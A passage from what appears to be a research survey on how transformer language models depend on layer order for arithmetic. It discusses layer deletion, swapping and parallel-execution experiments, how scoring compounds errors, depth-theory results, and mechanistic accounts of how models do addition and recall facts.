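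Garcia found that for layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3 8B, the KL divergence was 0.056 after an interchange and 0.334 after a replacement. In Llama 3.1 8B, interchange did less harm than replacement for all 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, and the ratio of interchange harm to replacement harm averaged 0.30. These results fit Sun and colleagues' finding that filling the middle of a model with copies of one layer was worse than any reordering.

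Swapping two layers is less disruptive than replacing one with the other, but this advantage soon disappears as the layers get further apart. Garcia reports that in Qwen3 8B the ratio of disruption from swapping to disruption from replacement averaged 0.49 for neighbouring layers and 0.98 for layers three apart. Reversing a block of ten layers moves the outermost ones nine places, which is a much larger change than swapping neighbours.

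Garcia also argues that if two layers can trade places, neither depends much on the other's output, but this doesn't follow. In the earlier example with ten layers that each add a tenth of what they receive, every order gives 2.59, because ordinary numbers can be multiplied in any order. Running the same layers in parallel gives only 2. Each layer builds on the ones before it, but it doesn't matter which ones they are. Tolerance of shuffling is therefore weaker evidence of independence than tolerance of parallel execution.

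His measurements also average over general text, which can hide rare failures. For the most similar pair of layers in GPT-2 Medium, an older and smaller model, KL divergence after a replacement averaged 0.036 but reached 0.25 on the worst prompt. Arithmetic might be among the rare cases where position matters a great deal, and this would barely show up in a test on ordinary text.

### How scoring magnifies small errors

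Multi-step problems may suffer most because of how they are scored. If a solution has n steps, the model gets each step right independently with probability p, and any error spoils the answer, then it gets the answer right with probability pⁿ. At 98% accuracy per step, it solves 90% of five-step problems. If damage lowers accuracy per step to 90%, it solves only 59%. In relative terms, accuracy falls by about 8% on a single step and about 35% on the whole problem.

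An error rate of 1% per step leaves 95% of five-step solutions correct, but only 37% of hundred-step ones. Compounding errors could therefore explain why AIME24 scores fall before GSM8K scores do, and why a model can lose most of its ability on long problems while its multiple-choice scores stay almost normal.

Errors that compound across steps could explain much of the gap between tasks under parallel execution. With five pairs of layers in parallel, Qwen3 4B keeps 63% of its GSM8K score and between 85% and 98% of its above-chance score on the five multiple-choice tests. If every GSM8K problem had five equally hard steps, the model would be keeping 91% of its accuracy on each step, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.63. With seven pairs, it keeps 21% of its GSM8K score, or 73% per step under the same assumption, and 75% to 93% of its above-chance score on the multiple-choice tests. By this estimate,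 a single arithmetic step is about as robust as a multiple-choice question at five pairs and only somewhat less robust at seven.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumed number of steps. With three steps instead of five, the retention per step would be 86% at five pairs and 59% at seven, and 59% is far below the figure for any other test. The estimate also assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Compounding can clearly account for a large share of the gap, but we can't tell from the scores whether it accounts for all of it. It also doesn't explain why the individual steps go wrong.

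Exactness can matter even when the answer is a single word. On HellaSwag, a disturbance that makes all four endings less probable by the same factor doesn't affect the model's choice, because the ranking stays the same. When the model has to produce a word, the right one must be more probable than every other word in the vocabulary. After deleting one layer from Qwen3 8B, Garcia found that the model kept 95.7% of its accuracy on HellaSwag and 96.0% on ARC-Easy, but only 74.9% on LAMBADA, where it had to predict the exact last word of a passage. Correcting for guessing would lower the first two figures a little but not close the gap. LAMBADA involves no arithmetic or written intermediate steps, so a large loss on a test can't by itself show that the test requires calculation.

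### The same questions with different scoring

The most direct test of the scoring explanation is to keep the questions fixed and change how the model answers them. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* does this with MMLU, deleting one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. When the researchers scored the probabilities of the given options, only deleting the earliest layers hurt performance much. When the model had to write out its answer, deleting middle and deeper layers also caused substantial drops.

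The scoring method can therefore change which layers appear important, even though the questions require the same knowledge. Written answers are scored more strictly than ranked options, but when writing an answer the model may also reason first, or fail to state its choice in a form the grader can recognise. Any of these differences could cause the extra loss.

In the same study, deleting a single layer from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, by at most 6 percentage points, or 8 under a second scoring method. On GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, deleting certain layers lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by more than 50 points. These figures exaggerate how much more robust mathematics is when the model only has to choose an answer, because MathQA has five options and guessing gives 20%. A model that scores 40% when intact would have only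 20 points to lose before reaching chance, so a 6-point drop would be almost a third of that margin.

MathQA also differed from HellaSwag, although both were scored the same way. Accuracy on HellaSwag depended heavily on the earliest layers and hardly changed when the researchers deleted a middle or late one. On MathQA the drops were smaller but continued into the middle layers, which is some evidence that mathematics relies more on that part of the model.

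In the TriviaQA tests by Nepal and colleagues, the model wrote its answers to trivia questions, yet deleting a middle layer did relatively little harm. Having to generate an answer is therefore not enough to cause a collapse. However, the grading was lenient. A response counted as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it, so rambling did not lower the score. The answers were also usually only a few words long, so errors had little chance to compound.

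### Arithmetic without a long answer

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) give the fullest reply to the scoring explanation in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They deleted one layer at a time from versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions, and compared results on three tasks that require a written answer: GSM8K, a programming test called HumanEval+, and XSUM, in which the model summarises a news article. Deleting certain layers sharply lowered performance in mathematics and programming, but summaries stayed about as good as before unless the deletion left the model unable to write coherent text.

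This is further evidence that writing an answer is not enough to cause a collapse. It doesn't rule out the need for exactness as a possible cause, because a summary with poorly chosen words can still earn most of its score, while one wrong bracket makes a program fail.

Summarization also holds up poorly in some of the study's own results, so mathematics isn't always the first task to fail. When Shrestha and colleagues deleted a quarter of the layers and then fine-tuned the model, Mistral never kept more than 11% of its XSUM score, though one of these versions kept 42% on GSM8K and 88% on another programming test. One version of Llama kept 63% on GSM8K and 3% on XSUM. The researchers noticed elsewhere that Mistral sometimes kept rambling after giving a valid answer, which might ruin a summary without affecting the final number in a calculation.

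A better argument against the scoring explanation comes from a test with no written working. Shrestha and colleagues gave the model 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and compared the probabilities of the ten digits as the first token of the answer. They counted the answer as correct if the right digit was the most probable. This is a ranking task, much like HellaSwag with ten options, and the model writes no steps over which errors could compound. Yet deleting layers near the middle of Llama caused large drops in accuracy, and the same layers tended to matter for GSM8K.

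The result still does not show why the arithmetic fails. To solve (7 + 5) − 6 in one pass, the model may first have to compute 12 and then subtract 6 in a later layer, which would be serial composition. It may instead combine evidence about all three numbers without ever representing the 12. A comparison with single additions, such as 4 + 2, would help. If performance fell much more on problems with two operations than on problems with one, the loss of an intermediate result would be a more likely cause than a general weakness in arithmetic.

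Examples of longer answers also suggest that the error lies in the calculation itself. In one problem, a man has 32 chickens that each lay six eggs a day, and the model has to find how many eggs he collects in a week. A Llama, Qwen or Mistral model can still set up such a problem correctly after losing a critical layer. But in the example Shrestha and colleagues give, the model writes 32 × 6 = 364 instead of 192, then multiplies 364 by 7 and gets 2,448 instead of 2,548. Nepal and colleagues report similar mistakes. Without layer 23, Qwen divides 120 by 0.4 and gets 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama divides 20 by 8 and gets 4 instead of 2.5.

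In all of these examples, the model uses suitable operations and writes clearly. Selected examples can't show how common such errors are, but Shrestha and colleagues also measured repetition and variety in the text. In Qwen and Llama, text quality was largely unchanged when layers were removed near the points where removal most harmed mathematics and programming. In Mistral, deleting layer 24 made the text much more repetitive without a matching drop in task scores. Looping may be a major cause of failure in the very long solutions that Wang and colleagues studied, but it can't explain these failures on short problems.

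The programming results suggest that the fragile layers do more than arithmetic. When Shrestha and colleagues deleted layer 23 of Qwen2.5 7B, which Nepal and colleagues had identified as the model's most important layer for mathematics, the model made many more errors in matching brackets. Matching brackets requires keeping track of which ones are open but involves no arithmetic. Layer 23 might therefore support several kinds of exact, rule-based operations, in which case deleting it would remove more than a circuit dedicated to arithmetic.

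### What fine-tuning recovers

If deletion mainly disrupted the form of the model's answers, fine-tuning should repair most of the damage. Shrestha and colleagues tested this under favourable conditions. They removed seven or eight layers from each model, had the intact model write solutions to the GSM8K training problems, and trained all the shortened model's weights on about 54,000 of these solutions.

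Llama solved 79.3% of the test problems when intact, 0.9% after the deletion, and at best 51.5% after fine-tuning. Qwen fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral scored 46.1% when intact and reached only 11.3% after fine-tuning. Llama and Qwen regained most of what they had lost, so the lasting damage was much smaller than the initial drop in their scores. But all three models remained well below their intact scores, even though they had been fine-tuned on the kind of problem in the test.

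That gap does not reliably measure what the missing layers did. In another experiment, Shrestha and colleagues also deleted a quarter of Llama's layers but fine-tuned it on solutions to a broad mixture of instructions. It kept 76% of its GSM8K score, compared with 65% after training on GSM8K problems alone. Mistral also did better with the broader data, and reinforcement learning on GSM8K then raised it to 28.5%. Training on GSM8K alone, supposedly the most favourable method, was therefore not the best for these two models, and a different method might recover more.

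Much longer training did not close the gap either in the one case Shrestha and colleagues examined. Nvidia made that model, Minitron, by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and then training it on about 94 billion tokens, with the full model as its teacher. After Shrestha's group fine-tuned it further, Minitron solved 23.9% of GSM8K problems, about half as many as the full model. On the short arithmetic problems, it scored 13%, compared with 58% for the full model, and fine-tuning did not restore the ability.

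The arithmetic result is hard to reconcile with scoring as the main explanation. After subtracting the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, Minitron keeps only 6% of the full model's score when it has to answer at once, but it keeps 49% on GSM8K. If errors compounding over a long answer were the main problem, GSM8K scores should fall more, because its answers are longer. A shortage of layers in a single pass would explain why they fall less, because on GSM8K the model can write down one result before it calculates the next.

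Minitron is only one model, though, and Shrestha and colleagues treat it as suggestive evidence. Removing half the layers also removes a large part of the model's parameters, so it may have lost both serial steps and stored knowledge about sums. Nvidia's researchers reported better results after further training on mathematics and programming, which the public version had not received.

### Comparing interventions at equal damage

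None of the studies above controlled for overall damage by comparing interventions that were equally harmful in general. They show that mathematics suffers more than other tasks when layers are deleted or reordered, but each intervention disturbs the model to a different degree. To find out whether order matters in particular, researchers would have to take the middle layers of one model and separately shuffle them, run them in parallel, delete some of them and add noise to them. They would have to adjust the four interventions until each did the same overall damage, then compare scores on individual tasks.

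KL divergence on ordinary text, which Garcia uses, would be a suitable measure of overall damage. For the noise, researchers could adapt a method from *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), which adds random numbers to the output of every attention and MLP part. Their standard deviation can take any value, so the noise is easy to match to the other interventions. The study tested whether models can recognise such disturbances, and didn't compare mathematics with other tasks.

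The explanations make different predictions for this experiment:

| Explanation | Expected result at equal overall damage |
|---|---|
| General fragility | GSM8K falls further than HellaSwag, by about the same amount under all four interventions |
| Scoring | Written MMLU answers also fall sharply, while one-token arithmetic holds up about as well as other ranking tasks |
| Serial composition | Arithmetic loses more from shuffling and parallel execution than from noise, even when the answer is one token |

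More than one of these explanations could be true. A model might lose 20 points on GSM8K under noise because arithmetic is fragile, and another 20 under shuffling because arithmetic needs the layers in order. The experiment would measure the two losses separately, which can't be done from the existing results.

Ordinary text may be a poor basis for matching the interventions if it rarely contains the kind of computation that shuffling disrupts. Researchers could also match them on HellaSwag accuracy and check that the results agree. Adding a little noise at every layer would complicate the comparison, because errors build up along a chain of layers and would hurt a serial computation more than one in which layers contribute independently. Adding all the noise at a single layer would avoid most of this build-up. Comparing the two kinds of noise would help test whether arithmetic depends on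 long chains, because if it does, it should be especially sensitive to noise spread over many layers.

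## Composed steps and accumulated contributions

Testing whether arithmetic depends on chains of layers requires a clear definition of a chain. Two layers form a chain when the later one needs the earlier one's result, but not when both read the same input and contribute to the answer separately.

Let w be the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of the right answer relative to its rivals. Layer j's direct contribution to the answer is then the dot product w · fⱼ. In an accumulated lookup, several layers make positive contributions, and each would contribute about the same if it read h, the stream as it stood before any of them ran:

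w · fⱼ(h + earlier updates) ≈ w · fⱼ(h).

The final score is then close to w · h plus the sum of the terms w · fⱼ(h), and the order of the terms does not affect the sum.

In serial composition, layer i writes a result into the residual stream, and layer j reads it and adds an update that depends on it. Researchers can test for this by running the model on one problem while giving layer j the update that layer i produced on a second problem. If layer j then pushes the output towards the second problem's answer, it was using layer i's result. If it only pushes less strongly towards the first problem's answer, the unfamiliar input may simply have disrupted it.

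### A two-layer chain

Let a, b and c be three orthogonal directions in the residual stream. Layer 1 adds b when its input contains a, and layer 2 adds c when its input contains b. The original input is a, and the correct answer is c.

| Way of running the two layers | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary order | a + b + c |
| Parallel, updates summed | a + b |
| Parallel, outputs averaged | a + ½b |
| Reversed | a + b |

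Only the ordinary order produces c. In the other three cases, layer 2 still works but never receives b.

Now suppose both layers read a and each adds c. The result is a + 2c whether the layers run in the ordinary order, in reverse, or in parallel with their updates summed. Averaging their outputs or deleting one layer gives a + c, which still favors the right answer, but less strongly.

A chain of k steps in k different layers still works after a random shuffle only if those layers stay in their original order. All k! orders are equally likely, so the chance is 1/k!. Steps outside the shuffled block don't count towards k. If each of Sun and colleagues' random orders stays fixed for a whole test, a task that depends on one two-layer chain should keep about half of its score on average. Calvo González and colleagues drew a new order for every pass, which hurts written answers much more. If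 the model needs the same two-layer chain at each of ten tokens, it gets all ten right about once in a thousand tries.

Pairwise parallel execution disrupts fewer chains than shuffling does, because it breaks a chain only if two of the chain's layers share a pair. If the steps lie at random among 18 layers in nine pairs, a three-step chain stays intact 82% of the time and a five-step chain 47%, compared with 17% and less than 1% under shuffling. A chain that uses two neighbouring layers is more likely to break, since 9 of the 17 sets of two neighbouring layers run in parallel.

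### From task differences to serial composition

The argument that mathematics relies on serial composition has three premises and a conclusion, and a further claim often comes with it:

1. Running a block of layers in parallel breaks every serial composition inside the block.
2. It harms GSM8K much more than it harms tests such as HellaSwag.
3. Its other effects on the model do not harm GSM8K more than they harm those tests.
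4. Therefore the intact model relies on serial composition in that block more for GSM8K than for the other tests.
5. The composed steps are steps of reasoning about the problem.

When the layers in a block run in parallel, none of them can use another's output, so any composition between them is lost. GSM8K scores also fall more than scores on the other tasks, at least in most models. It is less certain that the lost composition causes this larger drop, because parallel execution also gives layers unfamiliar inputs and changes the size of their updates, and either could hurt GSM8K more.

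The claim about reasoning doesn't follow from the claims before it, even if they are all true. An induction head clearly composes steps serially, but it only copies a token. Arithmetic might need the layers to run sequentially for a similarly mundane reason, such as having to move a digit to the right position before looking up a sum.

HellaSwag may still involve serial composition even if its score stays steady, because the layers before and after the altered block still run in sequence, and a short chain of steps there would be unaffected.

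### When weaker evidence changes the answer

Even an accumulated lookup can fail when the answer has to be exact. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes a toy model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6, using two circuits that don't use each other's results. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, and the other adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. "No" has a fixed score of 1.5, so the model answers yes for 12, which scores 2, and no for 8, which scores 1.

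Suppose an intervention reduces both circuits to 70% of their strength and leaves the fixed score unchanged. The number 12 now scores 1.4, and the model wrongly answers no, as it would for every other number. But if asked which of 7, 8, 9 and 12 is most likely to be divisible by 6, the model still picks 12, by 1.4 to 0.7. If both circuits instead double in strength, 8 scores 2 and the model wrongly answers yes. The yes-or-no answers are all correct only while the circuits have between 75% and 150% of their original strength, whereas the ranking is correct at any strength above zero.

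Choosing a digit can resemble the yes-or-no question. Layers outside the altered block may already favour some common digit, and the lookup has to supply enough evidence to overcome that preference. The same could happen on HellaSwag, but the right ending there has only three alternatives, while a digit has nine, and every digit in a three-digit number has to be correct. Arithmetic could therefore fail before other tasks even if it needed no serial composition.

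The answers change only if the damage is uneven. If the intervention also cut the fixed score to 70% of its value, 12 would still score higher, at 1.4 to 1.05. Averaging the outputs of parallel layers does uneven damage because it shrinks the updates inside the block but not those outside it.

### Memorised products

A product such as 6 × 7 seems to need only one lookup, since "6 × 7 = 42" probably appears many times in a model's training data. The model could even find the answer by accumulating evidence from separate layers. One layer could read the 6 and add evidence for the multiples of 6 up to 54, while another reads the 7 and adds evidence for the multiples of 7 up to 63, so that only 42 gets evidence from both.

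The same method fails for 4 × 6, because 12, 24 and 36 are all on both lists. To choose 24, some part of the model has to respond to the combination of 4 and 6. An MLP can do this, but only if attention has already brought both numbers to its position. If attention in the same layer brings them, the lookup fits inside one layer and still works when layers run in parallel. If an earlier layer brings one of them, the lookup spans two layers and fails when those layers run in parallel. A memorised product can therefore depend on layer order, and we can't tell whether it does from the multiplication problem alone.

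### Spare copies of a step

Duplicate layers can make a serial computation look as if it doesn't depend on order. Suppose two layers each turn a into b, and two later layers each turn b into c. The model can lose any one of the four and still produce c. A random shuffle prevents c only if both layers that need b run before both that supply it, which happens one time in six, compared with one in two without duplicates. Running all four layers in parallel still breaks the computation, because b isn't in the input they share. If a model still works after its layers are deleted or shuffled, that is therefore only weak evidence against serial composition.

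Language models contain parts that can stand in for one another. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when a model recalls a fact, disabling one attention layer makes another attention layer increase its effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied GPT-2 small, in which three attention heads move a person's name into the answer and eight others are known to act as backups. The damage from removing each head on its own hardly distinguished the backups from other heads. Ranked by that damage, a randomly chosen backup came above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the three main heads were removed, the figure rose to 94%.

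The effect of these backups grows only when the main heads are missing, so they aren't independent copies. Some of the growth may come from normalisation, which enlarges the remaining outputs when one component's output is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) credits Rushing and Nanda with tracing part of the effect to normalisation. But if a backup works by reading the main head's output, it couldn't do so when the two run in parallel. Both would then contribute at full strength to the same answer, giving it too much weight.

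A later layer can also depend on an earlier one in a way that isn't necessary for getting the right answer. *The Hydra Effect* found that late MLPs often lower the probability of the most likely token, and lower it less when the attention layers promoting that token are disabled. Parallel execution would disrupt this dependence too, but that might do little to lower scores on a test that only ranks the options.

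### How a model recalls a fact

Even recalling a single fact happens in stages. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

First, early MLPs add information about the subject at the position of its last token. Geva and colleagues measured this by converting the vector at that position into its 50 most probable tokens and calculating the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose to almost 50% in the later layers. In GPT-2, cancelling ten consecutive early MLP updates at that position reduced the share by about 88% on average, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

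Next, information about the relation, here "is owned by", reaches the last position in the prompt. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the requested fact. For 68% of the prompts in GPT-2, at least one attention update had the final answer as its top token. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was selecting one fact from many rather than copying the most prominent one.

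The later stages use what the earlier ones write. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the subject's vector from an early layer, the rate at which attention produced the answer fell by up to half. This serial composition requires at least two layers. Attention runs before the MLP in a GPT-2 layer and alongside it in GPT-J, so an MLP's output can reach attention only in a later layer.

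The chain may still be short, because the first layer does much of the preparation. When attention received only the raw embeddings of the words outside the subject, it produced the answer for 5% of prompts. When it received those words' vectors from after the first layer instead, it did so for 59%.

Chughtai and colleagues looked more closely at the last stage, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, and found that it works largely by addition. The model's final scores are close to a linear function of the residual stream, so they could read off how much each component adds to the score of each word. For a prompt asking which country the Colosseum is in, they found four kinds of contribution:

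- Some attention heads read the subject and promote facts about the Colosseum, including Italy and Rome.
- Others read the relation and promote many countries, including Italy and Spain, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the last position also promote many countries without favouring the right one.

The model outputs "Italy" because it is the answer that all the contributions support. The heads that read the subject even promote facts that are irrelevant to the question. For example, one of them promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

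Chughtai and colleagues define an additive mechanism as one whose components differ in which answers they promote, so two identical copies don't qualify. Accumulated lookup is broader and includes identical copies. They speculate that models tend to add up several simple circuits because this achieves a similar result with "fewer steps of composition". Their evidence comes from a small, hand-written set of prompts. Their early results suggest that in larger models the heads that read the relation depend more on the subject.

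Adding contributions at the end is compatible with the stages that Geva and colleagues describe. The heads that read the subject add their evidence independently, but they read a vector that early MLPs have already enriched. Running those heads in parallel with each other should therefore do much less harm than running them in parallel with the early MLPs. Experiments that alter only a middle block of layers keep the earliest and latest layers in order, so they may not reveal this dependence. Recalling a fact may therefore need serial steps even though factual knowledge survives these experiments.

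### How many layers a chain needs

A chain of k steps doesn't always need k layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies an extended version of the induction head's task, in which each token the model finds becomes the next one to look up. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last token is a. The previous a is followed by b, and the b before that one is followed by c, so the answer after two hops is c.

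Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer can make k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down). Each position first finds its own next link. In the following layer, it copies the link held at the position its own link points to, which gives it a link two hops long. The next layer makes the link four hops long, and the one after that makes it eight. Trained models closely followed this pattern. Models with four layers handled up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16, the largest number tested. The doubling is still serial, because each layer needs the links that the previous one wrote.

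Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, show that the number of reasoning steps L layers can complete also depends on the order of the facts in the prompt. In their idealised model of how attention passes information, that number is between 2ᴸ⁻¹ − 1 and (3ᴸ⁻¹ − 1)/2. The lower figure comes from joining two stretches of the chain in each layer. The higher figure is possible when the order of the facts lets a position join three stretches, its own and one on either side.

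In theory, a three-layer model can solve three-step problems, and four-step problems only when the third fact comes after the second and fourth. A trained three-layer model solved all the three-step problems and 46% of the four-step problems. Its accuracy on four-step problems was about 90% when the facts were in the required order and about 20% otherwise. On five-step problems, which exceed the theoretical limit, it scored 25%. The close match between theory and results suggests that the rules capture how small trained models do this task, though the experiments cover only very shallow models.

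Doubling works only if earlier positions have the information to combine steps in advance. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, construct a task where they don't. The prompt contains L functions to apply one after another, but most steps also depend on part of the question, which comes at the end, where earlier positions can't attend to it. They prove that a small model can solve this task with L + 1 layers but not with L. If every position could attend to the whole text, as in BERT, a number of layers proportional to log L would be enough.

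This proof shows that some tasks need a layer for each step, but it sets no practical limit on current models. For two layers, it applies only when the number of heads, multiplied by the size of each head and the bits of precision, is at most n^(1/256), where n is the length of the prompt. Even if that product were only 2, the prompt would have to be at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens long. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) gives a more usable result for a single layer, which can't compose two functions on n items if H(d + 1)p < n log n, where H is the number of heads, d the embedding dimension and p the precision in bits. For a layer with 32 heads, 4,096 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, this rules out success only above roughly 120,000 items.

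Facts stored in a model's weights are harder to chain than facts in the prompt. The model can start combining facts in the prompt at once because each has its own positions there, but it can't look up a stored fact until it knows the subject. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts and questions that chained two, three or four of them. In the four-step model they examined, the intermediate names appeared one after another in successively deeper layers, and the depth required grew in proportion to the number of steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether large pretrained models work through stored facts in this layer-by-layer order.

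Having enough layers also doesn't mean a model will learn to use them. On the larger of two data sets, Yao and colleagues needed ten times as many training questions for three-step reasoning as for two-step reasoning, and a hundred times as many for four-step reasoning. When they used only as many questions as two-step reasoning needed, accuracy on three and four steps stayed below 10%.

### The depth that remains

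The depth results roughly indicate what a model could still do after some of its layers run in parallel. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) adds results for two tasks to those for the k-hop chain. Recognising a regular language means reading a string while tracking which of a fixed number of states applies, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It takes 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for a string of n tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. Graph connectivity means deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. It takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, with some attention heads that can look ahead and a lot of padding in the prompt.

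The table applies these formulas to a model with 32 layers, first intact and then with half its layers in parallel. Running those sixteen layers as eight parallel pairs leaves 24 sequential steps, and running them as a single parallel block leaves 17.

| Steps in sequence | Hops in a chain | Tokens in a string | Points in a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | about 2 billion | 64 | 128 |
| 24 | about 8 million | 16 | 8 |
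| 17 | about 65,000 | 8 | none |

Merrill and Sabharwal put the limit for strings at 107 tokens with 32 layers, but the rounding in their formula reduces it to 64. These figures are what known constructions achieve, and a better design might exceed them. They also trained models with 6 to 24 layers to track repeated rearrangements of five objects, a hard case of the string task. The depth required for n rearrangements was close to 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, which gives about 310 rearrangements for 24 layers and 114 for 17.

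A grade-school word problem has far fewer steps than that, and a model that writes out its working gets a new pass through all the layers for each token. The two kinds of depth aren't strictly comparable, since arithmetic relies on stored facts and these constructions mostly don't. But the small GPT-2 models that Yao and colleagues trained chained four stored facts with only 12 layers. The GSM8K scores support the same conclusion. Llama 3.2 3B solves most of the problems, and it has fewer layers than the two Qwen3 models still run in sequence when they fail most of them.

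A model with half of its layers in parallel may therefore still have enough depth for the task, but it lacks weights that use that depth. The theoretical results concern what some transformer could do with a given number of layers, whereas these experiments freeze weights trained to work in a particular order. If layer 15 turns a into b and layer 16 turns b into c, running them in parallel prevents c from being produced, even though the model still has 31 of its 32 sequential steps. Further training might enable layer 17 to do the second step, but a frozen model cannot make that change.

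## How arithmetic breaks

Sun and colleagues show a full GSM8K solution that Llama 2 7B generated with about three layers near the middle running in parallel. The problem is to find the total cost of three sets of clothes.

| Calculation | Intact model | With parallel layers |
|---|---|---|
| Shorts, 16.50 × 3 | 49.50 | 50.50 |
| Pants, 22.50 × 3 | 67.50 | 70.50 |
| Shoes, 42 × 3 | 126 | 142 |
| Total | 243 | 192.50 |

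The altered model chose the right operations in the right order and copied its three products unchanged into the last line. Only its arithmetic was wrong. It miscalculated all three products and then added them incorrectly, since they sum to 263, not the total it gave. Sun and colleagues take this as a hint that arithmetic depends especially on layer order.

A model seems to plan a calculation and execute it separately. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) summarises earlier work in which models first formed an abstract representation of the operation a word problem calls for and only then computed the result. In a written solution, the plan is finished once the model has produced "42*3=", and only a short multiplication remains. Llama 2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so 126 takes three passes through the layers.

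The model may also have planned correctly because the planning was easy. After the first line, it could repeat the pattern "price times three". One solution isn't enough to show that planning is generally more robust than arithmetic, although models with deleted layers also tend to set problems up correctly and then miscalculate.

### Getting the numbers to the last position

To answer "A + B + C =" in a single pass, a model has to use attention to bring the three numbers together. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) located this step in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and encodes any number up to 999 as one token. They removed as much communication between positions as they could while leaving the model able to do the sums.

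Through layer 14, the vector at each position was replaced with its average over many prompts of the same form that had the same token there. This average reflects the number at that position and the type of problem, but not the other numbers. In layers 15 and 16, only the last position could read from the others. From layer 17 on, that position could read only from itself and the marker that opens the text.

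This stripped-down model solved 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that the full model solved. The two transfer layers were also necessary. In the full model, stopping the last position from reading the others in layer 15 alone sharply reduced accuracy on every arithmetic task. Doing the same in layer 16 affected all but two tasks. Five of the 64 attention heads in these layers were enough for 95.5% accuracy. One head in layer 16 reads mainly the first number, while two in layer 15 read the second and the third.

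Multiplication fits this explanation less well. The stripped-down model kept 71% of the correct products in Llama 3 8B and 50% in Llama 3.1 8B. On short word problems and Python programs it kept 2% at most, so understanding a word problem must need communication between positions that typed sums don't. This suggests one reason planning might still work when execution fails, which is that a parallel block around layer 16 leaves the early layers unchanged but disrupts the layers that retrieve the numbers.

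Other models spread the transfer over more layers. For Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, Mamidanna and colleagues had to allow seven or eight transfer layers, and the reduced models still kept only 44% to 79% of the correct answers to two-number problems.

### A bag of small rules

Once the numbers reach the last position, the MLPs there do most of the computing. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the model matter by replacing each part's output, one at a time, with its output from another problem. A few attention heads and most of the MLPs accounted for 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance, measured by the correct answer's score relative to that of the highest-scoring token.

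Within each of the later MLPs, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule about the numbers. For example, one neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

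Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 165 and another favours results that end in 8. Together they single out 158. Neither rule depends on the other's output, so this is an accumulated lookup. It should still work if the layer order changes, as long as both numbers are already available.

The rules do have some order, though. Nikankin and colleagues distinguish direct rules, which respond to both numbers and promote answers, from indirect ones, which respond to a single number and often write information for later layers. Running the layers in parallel would keep that information from reaching the layers that use it.

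Averaging would harm even the direct rules. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it got wrong. In the wrong ones, the matching rules added slightly less in total to the correct answer's score, though there were no fewer of them. If a weak total can cause mistakes in an intact model, cutting every update in a ten-layer block to a tenth should cause many more, whether or not the rules depend on one another.

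They also trained a linear classifier to read the answer from the residual stream. It succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. This is good evidence that the numbers have reached that position by layer 16, but weaker evidence that the model has already added them. If the stream held the two numbers as plain quantities a and b, the classifier could do the addition itself by giving each candidate answer c the score c(a + b) − c²/2, which is highest when c = a + b.

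### Addition on a dial

Other researchers describe the computation as a sequence of stages. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent a number a partly as a plain quantity and partly as positions on several circles:

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

On the circle with T = 10, the number 36 is six tenths of a turn and 59 is nine tenths. They add up to one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of the sum. On the circle with T = 100, the same sum ends at 95 hundredths of a turn. One unit is 36 degrees on the T = 10 circle but only 3.6 degrees on the T = 100 circle, so an error of 10 degrees on each would shift the reading of the whole number by about three without changing the last digit read from the T = 10 circle.

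Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this procedure most closely in GPT-J, which solves 80.5% of additions of two numbers below 100:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position.
2. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a representation of the sum.
3. MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn the sum into scores for possible answers.

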